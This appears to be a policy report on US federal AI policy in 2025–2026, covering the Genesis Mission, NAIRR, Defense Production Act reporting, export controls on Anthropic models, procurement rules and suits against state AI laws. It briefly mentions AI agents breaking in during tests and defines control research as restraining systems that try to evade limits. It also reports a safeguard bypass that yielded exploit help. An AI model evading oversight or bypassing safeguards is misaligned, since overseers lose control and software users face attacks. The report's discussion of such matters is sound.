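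The main limit is money, which still has to come from Congress. A President can tell the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to favor AI when choosing grant applicants, but a grant for an AI model of a fusion reactor uses money that could have gone to other research in the same account. In June 2025, *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* reported that Congress had not "fully authorized or appropriated" either of two plans for public AI research computing. One was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF was already running as a pilot. The other was FASST, an Energy Department program for science and national security. Five months later, Trump used an executive order to start a program with much the same aims as FASST.

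### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed the order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. Congress funded the Manhattan Project, but the Genesis order provided no money. Officials said they wanted to reverse a slowdown in scientific progress since the 1990s, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025). The Energy Department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, which will be hard to check because there is no agreed way to measure either.

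Energy Secretary Chris Wright runs the Genesis Mission within his department, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs it day to day. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, leads it across the government through the National Science and Technology Council. Wright controls the department's 17 national laboratories and their computers, but neither he nor Kratsios can make the health or defense departments hand over their data. The mission therefore depends on data-sharing agreements between departments.

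#### The platform and its deadlines

Wright's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to join the laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. A team looking for a magnet that needs no imported rare earths might use it like this:

1. The team trains a model on decades of federal data about materials.
2. AI agents use the model to propose new compounds.
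3. A supercomputer simulates the compounds and rejects most of them.
4. A robotic laboratory makes the remaining few and measures them.
5. The measurements go back into the data, and the agents propose a better set.

The full text of the order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reprints, sets these deadlines:

| Latest date | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | The Secretary proposes at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
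| February 22, 2026 | The Secretary lists the computers, storage and networks available; the science adviser reviews the proposed challenges |
| March 24, 2026 | The Secretary chooses the first datasets and models, and plans how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| July 22, 2026 | The Secretary reviews laboratories and production sites where AI could direct the work |
| August 21, 2026 | The Secretary seeks to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
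| November 24, 2026 | The Secretary sends the President the first annual report |

The August deadline is the only one that concerns a working system. It required Wright only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, and only if funding was available.

#### Rules on data and security

The order's security rules mostly cover who can use the platform and what they can take from it. Wright must vet outside users and hold them to rules on classified information, privacy and exports. He must also protect the platform's supply chain and write standard agreements for sharing data and models. These precautions make sense because the platform gathers data from many agencies.

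Wright also has to set a policy on who owns inventions that come out of AI-directed experiments. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law, so a company that joins a project will want to know how much of the work its scientists must do themselves.

#### Company partnerships

The Energy Department founded the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to bring in companies and other partners. By October, 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, together about 70 percent of the total. Anthropic and Google also contributed.

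These pledges are worth less to the government than the same amount in cash, because a credit can usually be spent only on the giver's own products, and the giver sets the price. Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, described a model in which companies contribute in the hope of later revenue. A laboratory that spends two years building its software around one company's chips may well buy more of them when the free credits run out. Still, the credits give government scientists access to models and hardware that the department might not have been able to afford.

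#### Grants and results in the first year

In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million in grants for work on 21 of the challenges. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as for any comparable program it had run. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reported that it chose nearly 300 projects in July, across all 50 states. Wilkinson gave the exact figure as 278. Large teams had to include a company to be eligible, and more companies took part in these projects than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits.

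In October, the department added six small projects and 12 larger ones. The larger ones are worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Some or all of this money may come from the $293 million, so adding the two sums could count the same money twice. On the same day, the department announced $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). It also launched a graduate fellowship. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) describes it as training in both AI and a scientific field. Trump had asked for such fellowships in the order.

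The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), published on the order's first anniversary, lists what the mission had achieved by then:

- 297 research projects at 369 institutions
- $2.5 billion in tools and computing from consortium partners
- 33 national challenges, up from 26
- participation by 20 federal agencies
- a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory

NASA was among the agencies that joined the Genesis Mission during the year, as Taveau (2026) announced in July in *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery*.

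The department got the Lux machine running in less than a year. But the department and AMD had announced it in October 2025, a month before Trump signed the order, so it can't be credited entirely to the mission. The other items on the list are promises and counts of participants. The projects are too new to have produced much. For one of them, GridFM 2.0, the department says Brookhaven National Laboratory will simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours.

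The annual report may be a better record, because Trump told Wright to include measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes in it. But it goes to the President, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

The department also wants to build open-weight models, and in August 2026 it asked researchers and companies for ideas (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). Open models would let university scientists inspect and adapt the tools they rely on. A capable open model for biology would need careful testing before release.

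### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared system of computers and data for researchers. In January 2023, the task force proposed a system that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, but Congress did not fund it. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot within 90 days using resources that were already available.

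NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan said that 12 federal agencies and 25 outside partners had helped build it and that it would begin with 35 projects, GovCIO Media reported. Besides computing time, the partners contributed datasets, software, teaching materials and access to closed commercial models, according to *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024).

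#### How much computing researchers got

In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that the pilot's six government-funded systems could together perform 3.77 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, about as much as 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The pilot's researchers could use them only part of the time because other scientists needed them too. The computing set aside for AI projects came to about 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the six systems together could perform in about ten days.

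The pilot's total capacity was enough to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. Meta planned to buy more than 350,000 H100 GPUs by the end of 2024, equivalent to 70 times that capacity. Summit, an aging supercomputer at Oak Ridge, supplied 87.5 percent of the pilot's capacity, and its operators expected to shut it down that October.

For a typical academic, though, even a small share of the pilot's computing power was a big improvement. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Many useful experiments need only dozens of GPUs.

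The hardware has since improved. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a guide for applicants (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, January 2026), lists five systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips, along with many older ones. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages, at least two reviewers assess it, and a committee matches successful projects to machines. Researchers get an answer within three months, have a year to use the computing time, and must make their results public.

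Companies that provide resources sit on the matching committee, which could be awkward for a researcher who wants to look for flaws in their models. Applicants who ask only for government machines can hide their proposals from the private partners, but those who need access to a closed commercial model can't.

The guide also lists Nvidia's cloud service, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as NAIRR resources that were "on pause" in January 2026, which shows the risk of relying on donations. The Genesis Mission could face similar interruptions if its partners' priorities change.

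#### From pilot to permanent program

The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) counts about 900 research teams and educators. This figure is probably higher because it includes people who used the pilot for teaching.

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. In September 2025, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited proposals for an operations center. A year later, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

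The award is worth $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. It pays for a single website where researchers can find and request resources, for training and support, and for coordination among the providers. It does not pay for a large new supercomputer. NSF is spending more on related programs:

- $100 million for regional computing hubs, with ten to start, according to Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*
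- $83 million for national data systems, as NSF announced in 2026

Even with these sums, NAIRR is far smaller than the task force planned. It has outlasted the order that launched it because NSF could fund it from its general research budget and because the new administration found it useful. Its San Diego managers now describe it as a way for the wider research community to take part in the Genesis Mission.

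### Energy Department offices and testbeds

In 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools and testbeds to test whether an AI model's outputs could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or attack power grids and other infrastructure. The order also required the department to develop guardrails against those risks and to open an office to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies across its programs. The department opened the office in December 2023.

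The department also uses "testbed" to mean a facility for testing hardware. The AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory is a collection of experimental AI computers from companies such as Cerebras and Groq. Researchers use it, partly through NAIRR, to see how well new kinds of chips run their models. This testing has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to build the weapons-related tools. Laboratory scientists still did such work, for example through the TRAINS Taskforce, but the department's main AI assignment from the White House is now to speed up science.

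### NIST's research centers and evaluation platform

NIST also does AI research outside the Center. In December 2025 it put $20 million into two centers that it runs with MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. One develops AI for factories, and the other works on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

NIST joined the Genesis Mission on August 4, 2026, and will carry out two of its efforts through these centers, according to NIST (2026). Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* that NIST's agreement with the Energy Department's Office of Science covers quantum science, biotechnology and the design of new materials. Precise measurement matters in all three. For example, the accuracy of a model that predicts a material's strength is limited by the measurements it learned from, and NIST has made such measurements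 for more than a century.

A week earlier, NIST had introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected fields (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Such data makes the test fairer, as the Center's private test tasks do, so the platform could help a hospital or a manufacturer choose between products. Its value for safety will depend on which fields NIST selects.

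### How much of this research concerns safety?

No public figure seems to exist for the share of federal AI research spending that goes to safety. It would be hard to calculate, since a project to make grid software more reliable could count as safety, energy or computer science. The wording of the two orders and the known grants give a rough idea.

| | Executive Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Genesis Mission order (Trump, 2025) |
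|---|---|---|
| Main aim | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Faster scientific discovery |
| Energy Department's task | Tools to find dangerous capabilities in models, and support for AI in science | A national platform for AI in science |
| Main security concerns | Misuse of models, including for weapons and cyberattacks | Theft of data, unvetted users, insecure suppliers |
| Computing for researchers | NAIRR pilot | Access to the platform for vetted users |
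| New money | None | None |

The Genesis order does not use the word "safety". This omission matters most for the robotic laboratories, where AI agents may choose and run physical experiments. Trump directed Wright to review the "technical and operational standards" that such laboratories need, which could include limits on what an agent may do, but did not ask for such limits.

Comparing the two orders is a little unfair to Trump, because Biden's covered AI policy as a whole and the Genesis order covers one science program. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan does call for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* lists this research among the tasks the plan gives the Commerce Department.

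NAIRR's priorities have shifted too. In 2024, CSET described the pilot as intended particularly for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By January 2026, one of its six focus areas combined "interpretability, security and trust" with AI methods for scientific discovery. Safety researchers can still apply, but they now compete with applicants who want to automate experiments or train students.

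The grants that are clearly for safety are small. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, run with the charity Open Philanthropy, awarded $10.9 million in fall 2023. The Center's yearly appropriation is $10 million, about 3 percent as large as the single Genesis grant call of March 2026. At least nine of the 12 larger Genesis awards are for science and engineering, such as fusion energy, geothermal wells, enzymes and particle accelerators.

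#### Does measurement count as safety research?

On a broader definition of safety work, the government does much more. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the United States can't yet fully describe how AI systems behave or what risks they pose, and needs better measurement to make them secure. A company can't promise that an AI medical assistant won't give harmful advice unless its tests predict what the assistant will do with real patients. Research on jailbreaks, hidden back doors and poisoned training data also prevents harm directly. By this reasoning, NIST's evaluation platform and its infrastructure center are partly safety projects.

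Little of this work deals with controlling advanced models. Most benchmarks measure what a model can do when someone asks it to, and most security research is about keeping attackers out. Control research studies whether people can keep a capable system within its limits even when the system is trying to get around them. The break-ins by AI agents during tests in the summer of 2026 made that question urgent. A project that protects a water plant from hackers would not have prevented those incidents.

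Control research needs good measurement because researchers can't tell whether a monitor works without counting how often it catches a model misbehaving. But someone also has to build the monitor, and the known federal grants pay for very little of that work.

Narrowing this gap would not be especially expensive. The Federation's paper notes that researchers can study models that companies have already trained, which takes millions of dollars a year in computing, while training a leading model can cost tens or hundreds of millions. It estimates that a small national laboratory for this work would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Congress would have to fund the laboratory, and agencies that hire directly would still have trouble competing on pay, since new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the government's usual cap.

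Computing time is easier to find. If the companies agreed, the President could direct the Energy Department to set aside for control research 2 percent, or $50 million, of the $2.5 billion in tools and credits that companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission. NSF could also reserve part of NAIRR for this research. Neither step would require a new law.

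## Binding powers that an order can direct under existing statutes

A President can compel an AI company only by directing an official to use a power that Congress has already granted. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) reviews existing statutes for such powers and identifies the most promising, which include the Defense Production Act, export controls, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers.

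Biden and Trump have used or threatened to use several of these, and Trump has added lawsuits against states.

| Power | Main statute | Use for AI | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Reports on very large training runs (2024) | Developers and owners of large computing clusters |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | License requirement for Mythos and Fable (June 2026) | Anthropic |
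| Purchasing | Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 | Contract terms on ideological bias (since 2025) | Companies that sell language models to agencies |
| Lawsuits and grants | Laws on the Attorney General's litigation and on each grant program | Pressure on state AI laws (since 2026) | States, if they lose in court or accept the money |

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

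Biden used Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. He did not use the stronger Title I, which gives defense contracts priority.

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has the details in section 4.2. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The companies had to report on:

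- their training plans and how they protected the training process
- who held the model's weights and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, including tests related to biological weapons, hacking and self-replication

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. Commerce could use these reports to inform policy, but this part of the act gave it no power to stop a training run or a release.

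Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on January 26, 2024. That September its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed to make the reporting permanent. The proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company tells BIS about any training run or cluster above the threshold, including those it plans for the next six months. A notice on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15.
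2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing more to report confirms this for seven quarters in a row, after which it can stop.

BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It would have kept their answers confidential.

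Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not the underlying power, which came from Congress and which an older executive order had delegated to Commerce. A later Secretary could therefore send out a similar survey while the act is in force. Congress renews the act for limited periods, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, described an extension through September 2026.

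#### The threshold in numbers

Biden's order set the reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, meaning the individual calculations a computer performs during training. A common estimate for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software corrects the model's errors.

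| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |

The threshold for a cluster was 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Training typically runs at well under half of a chip's peak speed. At 40 percent, such a cluster would take about 29 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, Biden set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

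In 2024 BIS noted that the main threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Setting it that high made sense if each new generation would need much more computing than the last, but developers also learned to get more out of the same computing. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of those models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

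So if the rule had been in force in 2026, most of those training runs would not have triggered a report. But a single run above the threshold, or a large enough cluster, would still have brought Anthropic under the rule, and BIS could then have asked about the company's other dual-use models.

Part of the reason for the change is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to Kaplan's figures, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 performed almost identically after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The 2024 proposal did count computing used in reinforcement learning. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, is harder to account for because the small model's total doesn't include the larger model's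 training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation among the reasons that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability.

The Secretary of Commerce could have lowered the threshold, since Biden's order told the Secretary to keep it up to date. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would cover all three models in the table. But a lower threshold would also bring in more companies, including some whose models are well behind the frontier. A better rule would probably combine computing with test results, so that a model with dangerous capabilities would count even if its developer used little computing to train it.

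#### How far the act reaches

The reporting duty's legal weak point is its purpose, because Title VII allows studies of the industrial base, and the results of testing whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon do not obviously belong in one. BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, sensors and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to sabotage. It also argued that defense companies had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models. The first argument is fairly strong, but the second is weaker because it could justify reports on almost any dangerous technology.

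The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that such novel uses endanger the act's legitimate emergency role and that Congress should consider reforms before renewing it. A Lawfare analysis argues that neither the act nor the other national security statutes it examines would likely let a President force companies to submit models for government review.

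The Trump administration has also threatened to use the act more aggressively. In early 2026, defense officials warned Anthropic that they might invoke it to give the military broader use of Claude models without the company's consent, according to Courthouse News. According to Lawfare, the threat probably rested on Title I, which can compel a company to supply something. Biden's use of the act makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all. But requiring a company to answer questions is much easier to defend than ordering it to supply a product on terms it rejects.

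### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

The Commerce Department went much further in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict two commercial AI models. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export too.

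Commerce usually sets these requirements in published rules, but it can also impose one on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter. It has done this fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
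|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic shuts off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. |
| June 26 | Lutnick exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. |
| June 30 | Lutnick ends the license requirement for both models. |

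According to public reports, an American company prompted the first letter by warning senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. A user who bypassed the safeguards could get help finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It also said it could not block only foreign users on short notice, so American customers lost access as well.

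#### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letters, but the decision was not his alone. The officials involved in the White House's first discussions, as reported by Politico and cited by Transformer, included:

- Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent
- National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross
- three members of the White House staff

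Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, wanted demands friendlier to industry. Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The Center's tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome, although its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the Monday after the first discussions. This is a poor sign for voluntary testing, since the officials who imposed the restriction worked in the same department as the Center.

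The June 26 exemption let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Everyone else had to wait until June 30, when the restriction ended after 18 days. Lutnick wrote to the company that day that a license was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

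#### Was the order lawful?

The legal grounds Lutnick cited were a section of the 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that could end up with foreign military intelligence services. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter raised this concern about China and Russia.

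Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several problems with this reasoning:

- **The model as technology.** The act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item. Lutnick did not identify an item for which Mythos or Fable was needed.
- **Remote access.** Anthropic's customers send requests to a model on its servers and never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated this kind of access to cloud software as outside its control. A bill before Congress would extend its power to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it does not have that power now.
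- **Geographic reach.** The military intelligence rule covers specific countries, but the letter covered foreign persons everywhere, including a Canadian engineer in California.

The government's best argument is that a model that writes working attack code is dangerous even if the user never holds a copy, because a foreign spy agency could use it through an ordinary account. That is a good reason for Congress to cover remote access, but it does not show whether existing statutes already cover it.

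Commerce's past actions also count somewhat against its position. In January 2025, under Biden, it issued a rule controlling the weights of certain advanced closed models. In May 2025, it announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Thirteen months later, it restricted access to a finished model, which even that rule had not done.

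Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review of agency actions. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it reasoned badly. Lutnick's withdrawal of the requirement also probably left the court with little to decide, so the next company to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

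Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical criteria for the models it covers. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed a license, and the same criteria would apply to all of them.

#### The delay of GPT-5.6

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI did not get a letter. It showed the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before releasing them. On June 26 it announced the limited first release that officials had requested, calling it a "short-term step" toward wider release in the following weeks. The administration later approved the release, and the Center again had only a minor part in the decision.

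No official publicly cited a statute requiring the delay, but OpenAI's announcement came two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor to withdraw two models. OpenAI would have had good reason to agree even if it thought the government would lose in court, because a lawsuit could easily take longer than the delay.

A company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal, and the public may never learn what officials asked for. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit ethics group has sued for records of what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models.

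### Conditions on what the government buys

The government can also influence AI companies as a customer. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the President set purchasing policies that make federal buying more economical and efficient. A company that dislikes these policies can decline to sell to the government.

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order telling agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means a model should not favor what Trump called ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for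 them or can readily see them.

In a memorandum of December 11, 2025, OMB required agencies that buy a language model to make compliance with these principles a term of the contract. The agency must also get basic documents from the seller, including an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and its limits, and guidance for users. Users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. If the seller breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for the cost of removing the model.

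These terms may change developers' paperwork more than their models. Large developers already publish much of this information, and Trump's order lets a seller meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the instructions and tests that shape a model's answers. Agencies also have no agreed test for neutrality. An agency could count how often a model refuses to write in favor of each side of a political question, but equal refusal rates would not make its answers fair. The removal charge is a bigger threat to a small company, which might tone down its model's answers to avoid a dispute.

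The terms could face two legal challenges, the first of which concerns the 1949 act. Federal appeals courts blocked Biden's requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19, partly because they doubted that a power over purchasing covered workers' health. Trump's terms are safer on this point because they concern the accuracy of the product the government is buying, which any customer can ask for.

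The second challenge would rest on freedom of speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups adopt its view on prostitution to receive money for fighting HIV. The government may usually set conditions on how federal money is used, but it may not use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere. Trump's terms cover only the models that agencies buy, but a developer that sells one model to everyone might change it for all its customers and could then argue that the terms affect its speech outside the contract.

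The Defense Department used its buying power more bluntly in February 2026, when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over military use of Claude. That designation can shut a supplier out of defense work. Congress wrote the main defense statute on such risks to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems, so it is an awkward fit for a dispute with an American company over terms of use.

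### Lawsuits and grant conditions against state AI laws

With no federal law on AI models, several states have passed their own. Trump tried to weaken these laws in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. He argued that companies could not work efficiently under fifty sets of rules and that some states were forcing models to give false answers. He gave federal officials these tasks:

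| Official | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Set conditions on states' leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 |
| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output | March 11, 2026 |
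| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
| Heads of agencies that give grants | Consider denying discretionary grants to states with such laws, unless they agree not to enforce them | No date |

The Task Force was supposed to use Commerce's review to choose targets. In late April, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still said the review "was due" in March, which suggests it was late.

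#### The suits so far

On April 24, 2026, without waiting for the list, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI had brought against Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. The suit challenged a 2024 state law meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system contributes to unfair decisions about people in areas such as hiring or lending. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026), this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law.

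Trump had singled out the Colorado law in his order, writing that it "may even force AI models to produce false results", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Supporters of such laws would reply that an AI system trained on past hiring decisions can repeat past discrimination, so correcting for that need not make the system less accurate about who can do the job.

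Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it. That request was to be postponed until he finished writing the law's rules, but by mid-July Colorado had repealed the law. The federal government got much of what it wanted without a decision on its legal theories, so the case is a weak precedent against other states.

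Even after the repeal, a new federal proposal used Colorado's law as an example of what the administration opposed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, July 2026).

xAI has done less well in two cases of its own:

- **Minnesota.** The company challenged a ban on AI tools that turn pictures of people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. A federal judge refused on September 4 to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its passage to sue. The judge did not decide whether the law violated free speech, and xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.
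- **California.** A federal judge also refused to block a law that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where California is defending the ruling, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

These were private suits, so the Task Force did not lose them, but they suggest that judges will not block state AI laws just because a developer objects.

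In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The Litigation Task Force could not easily have taken on that work because Trump had made challenging state laws its "sole responsibility".

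#### Putting conditions on broadband money

The funding threat mostly concerns a $42 billion program to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The states' construction plans cost less than Congress had expected, which left roughly $20 billion for other uses. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for that leftover money, as far as federal law allows.

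Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the federal government can attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the program's purpose. To show that connection, the administration argues that conflicting state AI laws reduce the benefit of building fast networks, which many AI services need. The connection is weak, because a rule about discrimination in hiring software has little to do with extending fiber to farms.

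The bigger problem is that an agency can put conditions on federal money only if Congress has allowed them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have tied broadband funds to a pause on state AI laws. A state that lost its money could cite that vote as evidence that Commerce was imposing a condition Congress had considered and dropped. The threat of losing money could still work even if the condition would not survive in court, because a governor may delay an AI bill rather than risk funding for rural internet.

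#### Can an order override state law?

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and federal laws made under the Constitution override conflicting state law. The clause does not mention a President's policy preferences. Critics of Trump's AI order therefore object that it cannot override state law by itself, because Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI rules. *Medellín v. Texas*, in which a presidential memorandum failed to displace Texas's court procedures, supports their objection.

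The administration says the order does not cancel any state law by itself. The order directs the Attorney General to ask courts to do so, on the ground that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws, which suggests that an order could not do so alone.

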